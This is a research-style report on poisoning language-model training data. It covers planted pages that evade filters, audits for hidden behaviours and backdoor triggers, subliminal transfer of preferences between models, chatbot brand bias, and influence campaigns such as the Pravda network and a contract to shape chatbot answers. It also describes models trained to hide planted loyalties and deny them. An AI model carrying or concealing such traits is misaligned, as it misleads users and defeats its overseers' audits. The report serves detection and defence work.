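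The usual checks missed the planted examples. The models' scores on a general knowledge benchmark stayed about the same. A filter that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability would have been more likely to keep the planted examples than the genuine ones, because the planted ones were more fluent. A toxicity detector gave them a score of zero. Another language model, prompted to rate examples for bias from 1 to 10, gave the planted ones the same low scores as clean examples.

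The researchers' organisations did not allow them to test political propaganda, so they used harmless substitutes. In one test, planted examples taught a model to set children's poems in the United States when the prompt mentioned no place, and it did so 76 per cent of the time. This resembles a political slant more than an advertisement does, because there is no single word to search for. But a party preference would have to appear across many subjects, and this test covered only one narrow task.

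### Searching without a lead

Suppose someone has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, and the investigator has no idea what they are about. One document in four million is planted. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)ⁿ.

If 250 planted documents are scattered through a corpus of about a billion, a random sample of 200,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one. That is about the sample size researchers used to estimate the political slant of Olmo 2's training data. A 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 12 million documents, which would take one person 23 years to read at one a minute around the clock. For Olmo 3's cleaned web collection, which has 9.7 billion documents, the sample would have to be about 116 million. If the number of documents needed to change a model stays roughly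 constant, doubling the corpus doubles the number that must be read. Even then, the sample would probably contain only a few planted documents, and the reader would have to recognise them.

Software can examine the whole corpus, but it makes mistakes. Imagine an excellent filter that catches 99 per cent of planted documents and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others:

- Planted documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
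- Other documents flagged: 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is planted. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the filter could wrongly flag at most one ordinary document in four million. Real classifiers, such as the one researchers used on Olmo 2's data, are far less accurate than that.

A second filter with the same accuracy would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 245 planted documents if its errors were independent of the first filter's. They probably wouldn't be, because both filters would flag a sincere, enthusiastic printer review as advertising.

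Post-training data is much easier to search by random sampling. With 25 planted examples among 10,000, a random sample of about 1,130 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and a person could read that many in three working days. It would be harder to notice that a fluent summary of a review had no good reason to mention Gibble.

### Searching with a lead

An investigator who already suspects that a model favours Brindlow has far fewer documents to search. Suppose that 50,000 of the billion documents mention the brand, including all 250 planted ones. Suppose also that the planted documents first appeared on the web within the same three months, along with 1,750 other pages that mention it.

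| Documents to search | Number | Planted share | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| Documents that mention Brindlow | 50,000 | 1 in 200 | about 600 |
| Those that first appeared in the three months | 2,000 | 1 in 8 | about 22 |

The same imaginary filter also becomes useful when applied to the 50,000 documents that mention Brindlow. It would flag about 248 planted documents and only 50 others.

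Crawl dates help because a crawler records when it saved each page. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating the page as higher risk if visitors added text between them. However, a page can be published before its first capture, and a sudden burst of pages may simply be due to Brindlow launching a new printer.

Lists of known propaganda or marketing sites can also shorten a search, but they may miss most of the material, as they would have with the Chinese state text in CulturaX. An investigator who started with such a list might quickly find a few pages and wrongly conclude that there was little else.

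An investigator who finds one suspicious Brindlow article can use software to find its near-duplicates, by searching for documents that share long passages with it or, for reworded versions, have a similar meaning. Deduplication may have removed most of the copies before training, along with the evidence that somebody published the same article on hundreds of sites. The investigator should therefore search the crawl as well as the finished corpus, or ask the developer for a record of what deduplication removed.

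All these shortcuts depend on the investigator knowing what the planted text is about and being able to recognise it, but some training data looks harmless even to someone reading it. The shortcuts also help little against a backdoor, because the investigator doesn't know what to look for when nobody has seen the behaviour it causes.

### Testing the model instead of the corpus

An investigator who has no lead from the corpus can look for one in the model. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying kind of planted behaviour, because ordinary evaluations detect it fairly easily. Their ranking is reasonable for a general leaning towards a government or party, which many people test for. But a preference for one brand of office printer might go unnoticed for years because nobody thinks to test for it.

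In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent could find a model's hidden behaviour without seeing the training data. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as promoting itself, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to them. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

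The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with the best of the extra tools. This tool had another model write many varied openings, which the tested model then continued as plain text, as a base model would. Self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers, so the agent reliably found it by chatting. Behaviours such as a secret loyalty may appear only in particular contexts, so the agent could miss them by asking about other things.

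The best tool raised the success rate to more than 80 per cent when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when they had learned it from example conversations. Those documents stated outright what the model did. Brindlow's planted web pages, however, would praise a printer and need not mention any model, so having a model continue plain text might reveal much less.

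Backdoors are harder still, because the investigator must also find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to contain backdoors. They assumed an investigator who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison.

The most successful method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they set off the unwanted behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never found the real one. But the team had put the true trigger on the list of candidates. A real investigator would have to guess which phrases to include, and the number of possible phrases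 grows enormously with their length.

A token that sets off the behaviour is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because some models were so easily disrupted that almost any token worked. In one test, 97 per cent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. The team could rule out most of these false positives by measuring how each token changed the link between the prompt and the weights behind the behaviour.

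One group of models in *ToxScreen* had something close to a political slant, writing negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject and behaving normally otherwise. There was no trigger word for a token search to find. Among the most strongly affected models of each size, between 55 and 100 per cent of the answers that discussed Musk were negative. A tester would see the pattern within minutes of asking about him, but might never see it if they asked only about other public figures.

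Hughes and colleagues found one warning sign that a developer could look for without guessing the subject of the planted text. Planting a negative tone, either in general or towards Musk, changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. Average scores across four benchmarks changed by no more than about 2.5 points. However, planted examples made up 1 to 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data here. A few hundred pages in a web corpus would be a much smaller share and might leave no such sign. To spot the change, a developer would also need to know what the model would have scored without the planted examples.

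A broader approach is to ask the model about thousands of brands and public figures and compare its answers with those of earlier models. If Brindlow stood out, an investigator with access to the corpus could search for the name and read a sample of about 600 documents instead of 12 million.

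## Training data that passes on a preference without mentioning it

Searching a corpus for text about the thing a model prefers usually works for finding the source of the preference when people wrote the text, but it can fail when language models wrote it. The method relies on the text that creates a preference being about the thing preferred. For example, an investigator looking for planted praise of Brindlow searches for the name and expects to recognise the praise in the results.

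In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire a preference for owls from training on lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that does not mention it. It can happen when a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

### Owls and number lists

The experiment has five steps:

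1. Take a model and give one copy a system prompt telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "145, 267, 389".
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt.
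5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to name the owl. A control student trains on number lists from the same model without the owl prompt, which shows whether training on numbers is enough to change the answer. The researchers need this control because fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can also shift a student's preferences, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

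The teacher and student also have to be built on the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, a follow-up by some of the original team, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall that the love of owls passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers don't have a hidden meaning that any model could learn.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) is the best independent check. They trained each student on 10,000 answers and added politicians to the preferences tested. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences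 for animals. They did not test whether much subtler leanings, such as a slant in answers about tariffs, also pass on.

Reading the lists would not have revealed any of this. A simple classifier the team trained to tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The effect was far from universal. Ministral showed almost none, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. So a student that favours Brindlow might have had a teacher that favoured a similar brand.

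### Why any subject will do

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did and takes one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher's output. That step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose that learning to love Brindlow raised the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1. On a question about numbers, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output is therefore higher than the student's by

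0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Training closes this gap by moving each of the student's weights in proportion to the gap and to that weight's effect on the output. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. To see how far this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply each of the student's changes by the teacher's change to the same weight and add the results:

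0.05 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.025.

This always equals the step size times the square of the gap (0.1 × 0.5²), so it can't be negative. Although the question was about numbers, the student's weights have moved towards those of a model that favours Brindlow. If the two models had started from different weights, the same weight might have a different effect in each, and copying the teacher's numbers would not necessarily bring the student closer to the teacher's preference.

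The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts, using a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

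On 78 per cent of training steps, copying the meaningless outputs also pushed the student very slightly towards recognising digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student copied the three outputs as well as before. This suggests that many small pushes can add up, at least in a toy network.

### What the numbers carry

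*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether meaningful associations carry the preference. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and a clever enough reader could hope to spot such associations. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, which should blur meaningful associations and weaken the transfer. But the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights play a key role, though they ran only one version of the test and don't claim that it proves the cause.

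According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the owl prompt shifts the teacher's internal state in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift by imitating the numbers. Undoing the student's shift along that one direction removed more than half of the trait. This mechanism also explains why preferences rarely pass between unrelated models, which represent "owl" by different directions.

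The two teams disagree about teachers that get their preference from a system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe found that a single direction was enough to pass on the preference only if they had created that preference by adding a direction to the teacher's internal state (steering). For prompted teachers, no single direction they trained on the numbers reliably passed on the preference. The teams may disagree because they mostly used different models.

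### Fine-tuning and ordinary web text

Nearly all these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in three open-weight models.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time. After training with its standard system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time under that prompt at the best setting, but only 12.9 per cent of the time with an empty system prompt. The original results with OpenAI's models were stronger and more consistent. Nobody outside the company can explain why, because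 OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

Ordinary web text meets few of these conditions. It mixes the writing of millions of people with the output of many different models, and pretraining normally starts from random weights that no teacher shares. Existing demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples from one teacher, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). This research gives an investigator no reason to suspect that web pages about gardening taught a chatbot to prefer Brindlow.

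The risk is in fine-tuning on text that a model wrote. A developer might have an earlier version of its chatbot write thousands of worked mathematics answers, then train the next version on them. If the earlier version leans towards a political party, the next might inherit that preference from the mathematics. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) warn of this case in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They showed that preferences for particular animals can be passed on through mathematical reasoning and through summaries of news stories, though the results for summaries were erratic, with a preference for whales passing on almost every time and one for giraffes not at all.

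### Finding a trait that nobody can read

Because the data looks innocent, researchers look for the preference in the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the difference in its internal states over the first few words, and translated that difference into words. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given these results identified the preference without questioning the model.

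That was the only subliminal model they tested, and it had trained only on number lists. In models trained on false facts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject once the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text. When Hadley and Gultepe made a similar comparison, students of steered teachers gave clear results such as "Cats" and "CAT". Students of prompted teachers had learned their preferences at least as well, but gave words such as "loneliness" and "infants".

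Finding the trait before training on the data would be better. Hadley and Gultepe looked for it in the gradients that the data produced in the original model. When the data came from steered teachers, the gradients pointed slightly towards the right animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but the researchers could see this only because they had a list of animals to compare. The method failed on data from prompted teachers.

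*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) had more success by reconstructing the teacher's system prompt from the data. In theory, no prompt makes the data more probable than the one used to generate it. The paper's software, SALVE, first finds a set of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put them into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. SALVE also worked on data from which students had failed to learn the preference, so a trait can be in the data even if one student shows no sign of it. But the recovered prompts can also contain false details, such as "very judgmental about carbs" in one that correctly described flattery.

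In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published STIFLE, a method that does not require guessing what the trait is. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and compares the changes in the weights. Changes due to the teacher's trait should be similar across the datasets, while those due to the skills learned should vary, so STIFLE favours directions in which the average change is large relative to its variance.

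Suppose three datasets move the model by 2, 10 and 18 along a direction for some skill, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the direction for loving Brindlow. The shifts for the skill average 10 with a variance of about 43, so the ratio of average to variance is 0.23. The shifts for loving Brindlow average only 1, but their variance is 0.02, so the ratio is 50.

Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and tested it on a tenth. Removing it from the fine-tuned model suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. Moving the weights far along the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator can identify the trait this way. However, they tested only animal preferences in one Qwen model, and the method always returns a direction, even if the teacher had no trait to pass on.

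The methods differ in what an investigator must have before starting:

| Method | Models | Data | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues' comparison of internal states | The model before and after fine-tuning | None from the fine-tuning | None |
| Hadley and Gultepe's gradient check | The original model | The suspect dataset | A list of possible traits |
| Hu and colleagues' SALVE | The original model | The suspect dataset | For number lists, which model wrote them |
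| Egan and colleagues' STIFLE | The base model that teacher and student share | Several datasets for different tasks | That the same teacher wrote them all |

### The record of which model wrote the data

Developers can't count on cleaning the data, since Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) that some poisoned fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. Even if an influence function correctly ranked a list of numbers as the main source of a preference for Brindlow, an investigator would learn nothing from reading the list.

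When the content of training data doesn't reveal a preference, the main evidence of where the preference came from is the record of which model wrote the data. A teacher model with a preference for Brindlow printers may write lists of numbers that show no sign of it, but will probably recommend a Brindlow when asked about printers. An investigator who knows which model wrote the data can therefore test that model directly.

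A record of the model that generated the training data (the teacher) has to include its system prompt and any fine-tuning it had received, as well as its base model. Suppose an office-supply retailer tells its chatbot to favour Brindlow, then uses the same chatbot, with the same system prompt, to write arithmetic exercises for a new model (the student). Testing the underlying model without that prompt would reveal no preference. The base model is needed because it shows whether teacher and student share a starting point.

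A record of the training data should also name any model that chose or scored the data. Hu and colleagues studied a model that selected 25,000 pairs of better and worse answers from about 740,000 existing ones. The model wrote none of the answers, but its selection could pass on flattery or malice, even to unrelated models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers picked up a trait through the scores another model gave them. A record that listed only the author of each answer would name the student and omit the model that scored it.

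Even a complete record establishes only exposure. The student may have resisted the preference, as Ministral did, or acquired it elsewhere. But the record makes a causal test possible, and fine-tuning sets are small enough for a developer to run one. Dubiński and colleagues ran such a test for a skill instead of a preference. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. They then trained a second student on the original model's answers to the same questions, keeping every other setting unchanged. It scored 26.6 per cent, so the first student's improvement depended on which model had written the answers.

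## Telling advertising and planted propaganda from ordinary popularity

Suppose an investigator has found thousands of pages praising Brindlow printers in a training corpus, and a retraining experiment has shown that the pages changed the model's answers. The pages may exist simply because many people like the printers. Brindlow may have paid for them as advertising aimed at human readers. Or someone may have planted them to change what models say.

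A happy customer and a paid reviewer can write the same sentence, so the investigator has to look beyond the text to what people did.

| Evidence | If the printers are popular | If Brindlow promoted them | If someone planted the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to writers or sites | Rare | Usual | Usual |
| Owners of the sites | Many, unconnected | Brindlow, its agencies and shops that earn commission | Often one owner behind many names |
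| Identical text on many sites | Mostly short quotations | Common, as with press releases | Common |
| Publication dates | Spread over years | Bunched around product launches | Bunched, and after chatbots became popular |
| Human readers | Varies | The company tries to attract them | Few, and nobody tries to attract them |
| A contract or message that mentions chatbots | None | None | Possible |

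Most of these signs separate popularity from the other two explanations, but not promotion from planting. The strength of a sign depends on how much more often it occurs under one explanation than under another. In an invented example, 90 per cent of planted pages and 60 per cent of promotional pages have hardly any readers, so finding that a page has few readers multiplies the odds of planting over promotion by only 1.5. A contract that mentions chatbots might turn up for one planted page in 10 and one promotional page in 10,000, which would multiply the odds by 1,000. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 20 would move to about 1 to 13 on low readership alone, but to 50 to 1 on the contract alone. Low readership is weak evidence in practice too, because most honest web pages also have few readers.

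Praise for a product can come from both advertising and ordinary popularity. For example, a successful advertising campaign sells printers, and some of the buyers then write sincere reviews. The campaign caused those reviews, although nobody paid for them.

### Famous brands and unknown ones

Several research teams have measured which brands chatbots favour. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Models that ignored the names would have chosen it about one time in ten.

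A small advantage was enough to overcome this preference. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won half the time when it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3 per cent lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. When the invented brand was clearly better, the models chose the real one less than 5 per cent of the time. Across 14,395 trials, the brand name explained 1.2 per cent of the variation in rankings, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4 per cent. The brand's share depends on how widely the researchers varied the other attributes, so the name could still decide the answer among near-identical printers.

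None of this shows that advertising caused the preference. The models had presumably trained on a lot of text about CeraVe, including reviews, medical advice and complaints as well as advertisements, and none about the invented brands. An experiment on advertising would need two real brands that are equally good and equally well known, only one of which advertises heavily.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) compared how often real brands appeared in chatbots' answers. They asked three chatbots 80 shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy, with web search on and off, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured the popularity of 1,176 brands by how often Italians searched for them on Google. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches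 as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on.

Since the two figures are almost equal, web search doesn't seem to create the advantage, and most of it probably comes from the weights. However, Gemini searched the web in only 44 per cent of the calls that allowed it, so its two conditions were less different than they sound. People may also search for a brand because it is good, because it is cheap or because they saw it on television, and the audit can't separate these reasons.

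In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues had models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked higher on average with its real brand (3.21) than with an invented one (3.65). A famous brand did no better than a lesser-known real brand on the same page. When a model is given a product page, whether it recognises the brand seems to matter more than how famous the brand is.

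Of these teams, only Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured advertising itself. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, they asked six models, without web search, to recommend cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They then compared the prominence of 82 brands in the recommendations with each brand's advertising spending, press coverage, Google searches, online conversation and Wikipedia page views. Each of these five measures correlated with prominence when analyzed alone. When all five were analyzed together, Google searches were the best predictor, and advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction.

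Advertising may lead chatbots to recommend a brand more often by increasing searches for it, even if advertising makes no difference among brands with equal numbers of searches. Suppose every extra million dollars of advertising brings a brand 10,000 more searches, and every 10,000 searches go with 2 more recommendations per hundred answers. A brand that spends an extra million would then get 2 more recommendations per hundred answers, but no more than other brands with the same number of searches. Malthouse and colleagues warn that their results are only correlations.

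Chatbots also favour some brands over more famous competitors, which can look like sponsorship. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, questioned 102 models about 42 kinds of product. Their usual answer was Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked which they would pick. The pick differed from the best-known name in 26 of the 42 categories. In three sets of open models, most of the shift towards specialist brands came when developers trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. During this stage, the probability of choosing the specialist brand over the famous one rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points.

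Parikh searched 260,000 pairs from Olmo 3's post-training data for requests for advice in the 26 categories, and found only three in which the better answer named the models' preferred brand. The models apparently learned a general taste from judgments about other subjects, since they also began to choose pesto over ketchup. Indirect associations in the data could still have contributed. Planted advertising for Brooks seems an unlikely cause, though, because models from every major laboratory make this switch.

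### The missing test of brand counts

No published study appears to have counted how often brands appear in an open corpus and compared the counts with how often a model trained on that corpus recommends them. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, tracked 50 brands and found almost the same ranking in February and September 2026, but did not measure how often the brands appear in training text. The stable ranking is not evidence against the influence of advertising. Żatuchin requested the same model versions both times, and two of the three systems answered without web search, so pages published between the two tests could hardly have affected those two systems' answers.

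The closest work is *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), which counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training text, then asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular. For products, the rank correlation between the counts and the models' judgments was 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. These correlations are this high partly because the study used the 200 products with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Within the most-mentioned 200, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.43.

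Judging a product popular is also different from recommending it, as the Nike and Brooks examples show. But Parikh tested models from the same two Olmo families, so a researcher could combine the two methods without training any models.

Other results suggest that counting how often a name appears won't be enough. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied which news outlets models trust and counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten open corpora. Models ranked Fox News low despite its high count, and CNN and the BBC high despite their low counts. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025), models generally did better at matching products to shoppers when the product names were common in Dolma. That result is about the quality of recommendations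 and doesn't show whether models recommend common brands more often.

A proper test could go like this:

1. Choose 20 kinds of product and ten brands of each from sales figures, so that brands the model never recommends are included.
2. Count the documents in Olmo 3's corpus that name each brand, allowing for different spellings and product lines.
3. Have people read a random sample of each brand's documents and mark them as promotional, independent or neither. Press releases, the brand's own pages and articles with commission links count as promotional.
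4. Ask the base model and the finished model for recommendations many times, without web search.
5. Collect ratings from testers who buy the products themselves.

The researchers would then fit

recommendation rate = a + b × log(promotional documents) + c × log(independent documents) + d × test rating,

with a separate value of a for each kind of product. If b is clearly above zero, brands with more promotion get more recommendations than equally good brands with the same independent coverage. That would still be a correlation. To find the cause, the researchers could repeat part of the model's training with the promotional documents replaced by unrelated text, and again with an equal number of independent ones replaced. Even this would miss the sincere reviews that exist only because an advertisement persuaded someone to buy.

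Until somebody runs such a test, the nearest direct evidence is the paid press releases that DFRLab got Llama 3.1 to reproduce. Press releases are promotional by nature, so nobody has to find separate proof of payment. Paid promotion can evidently get into a model's weights, sometimes almost word for word.

CGTN released its announcement of the Iraq War documentary to coincide with a summit on democracy in March 2023, so it was probably trying to reach journalists and viewers rather than to influence language models. DFRLab did not report whether Llama recommends the companies whose press releases it had memorised, so we don't know whether those releases affected the model's preferences.

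### Writing web pages to influence chatbots

Some companies now write web pages to get a place in chatbots' answers. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of trying to raise a page in search results. Chu and Hou point out that companies do this because a place in ChatGPT's answer can be worth more than an advertisement below it.

In one experiment, researchers added sales language to the description of one invented product and left everything else the same. The invented brand beat a famous real one 73 per cent of the time when the description claimed authority, for example by citing a made-up clinical trial. It won 51 per cent of the time with customer testimonials and only 12 per cent with warnings of limited stock. When one of nine invented brands claimed authority, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100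 to 20 per cent, but when all nine did, its share was 94 per cent. Each company therefore has a reason to make such claims, even though they gain little if they all do.

Monaco and colleagues found almost no benefit from rewriting a page's style and structure while keeping every fact. Their rewrites moved a page by only 0.02 places in a ranking of five. This is compatible with the result for made-up clinical trials, because those add a claim rather than only changing the presentation. An honest company therefore has less to gain from rewriting its pages than a company willing to invent evidence.

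In both experiments, the models read the altered pages immediately before answering, as they do in retrieval. Neither team trained a model on those pages. A company that writes a page for chatbots to retrieve may never have thought about training. A crawler may still save the page, and a developer may later train a model on it. The promotion would then have reached that model by accident, even though the company wrote it for a machine. An investigator would need evidence that the company was aiming at training before calling the page planted material.

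### What the Pravda network is for

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later, NewsGuard counted about 150 sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 40 of them are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own articles. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts their 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day.

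Few people read these sites. The Decoder reports that one of them has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. If all 150 had 1,000 visitors a day, and every visitor read one article, each new article would have about 15 readers.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape models' answers. It adds that the English-language site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them all.

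The volume, the copying and the lack of readers make an ordinary news business unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the target is training data. Search engines use crawlers too, and anyone who wants a site to appear in search results has a reason to publish a sitemap. The operators may have wanted human readers and failed to get them, or a contractor may be paid per article. Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

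The timing is reasonably consistent with the theory that the Pravda network aims to influence AI, since DFRLab found that its English site had been growing since 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But Brandizzi dates this effort back to at least 2013, when 3,783 documents in Common Crawl matched a list of Pravda domains. That count also included unrelated newspapers, which probably account for many of the early matches, since hardly anyone was trying to influence chatbots in 2013.

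An order, a contract or a message in which the operators discuss training data would be better evidence that they meant to influence it. It could also help to show that the sites sent one version of an article to Common Crawl's crawler and another to a person's browser, because that would be hard to explain as an attempt to win readers. DFRLab reports neither kind of evidence, so this purpose is plausible but unproven.

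The main reply to the theory that the Pravda network has groomed chatbots is that they cite its sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from locations in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported a false claim and only 34 cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Microsoft's Copilot. Of those 34, 14 were answers to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were answers to questions that the team had matched to obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers to questions about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. The team argue that if the network had groomed the chatbots, its sites would appear in answers to many kinds of question.

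This is good evidence that the network had little effect on the answers most people get, but weaker evidence of what the operators wanted, because an attempt can fail. The two explanations can also both be true, since a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots with few resources would do well to choose subjects that nobody else writes about. Maristany de las Casas describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, and Lawfare treats accidental exposure and deliberate grooming as separate problems that occur together.

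The test used the chatbots' ordinary websites, which let them search the web, so the citations probably came from search results. To find out whether the network has changed any model's weights, researchers would have to repeat the questions with search off, on models trained after the network's sites had grown large.

### A contract to shape chatbot answers

At least one government has put in writing its aim of influencing chatbots. American law requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Department of Justice and file their contracts. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered a firm called Clock Tower X to work for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that the contract includes "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on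 GPT conversations".

Nearly every kind of evidence in the first table is available here:

- **Payments.** Sludge (2026) traces the contract from $6 million to $9 million in December 2025, and Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at $46.5 million by July. The Intercept (2026) used a later filing to identify subcontractors, including an AI company that runs a mass texting campaign.
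- **The client.** The register kept by the U.S. Department of Justice lists it as the State of Israel, through the German branch of Havas Media, an advertising group. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) declared a formal written contract with Havas.
- **Ownership.** Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* lists 11 sites with separate names and identities, all of which disclose that Clock Tower X runs them for Israel. One is Allyvia, which presents the case for the American alliance with Israel. Clock Tower X filed pages from it with the department.
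- **Readers.** Most of the sites have a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy.
- **Purpose.** Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites are meant to influence search engines and chatbots. He defended the work as correcting false claims, and pointed out that the filings are public.

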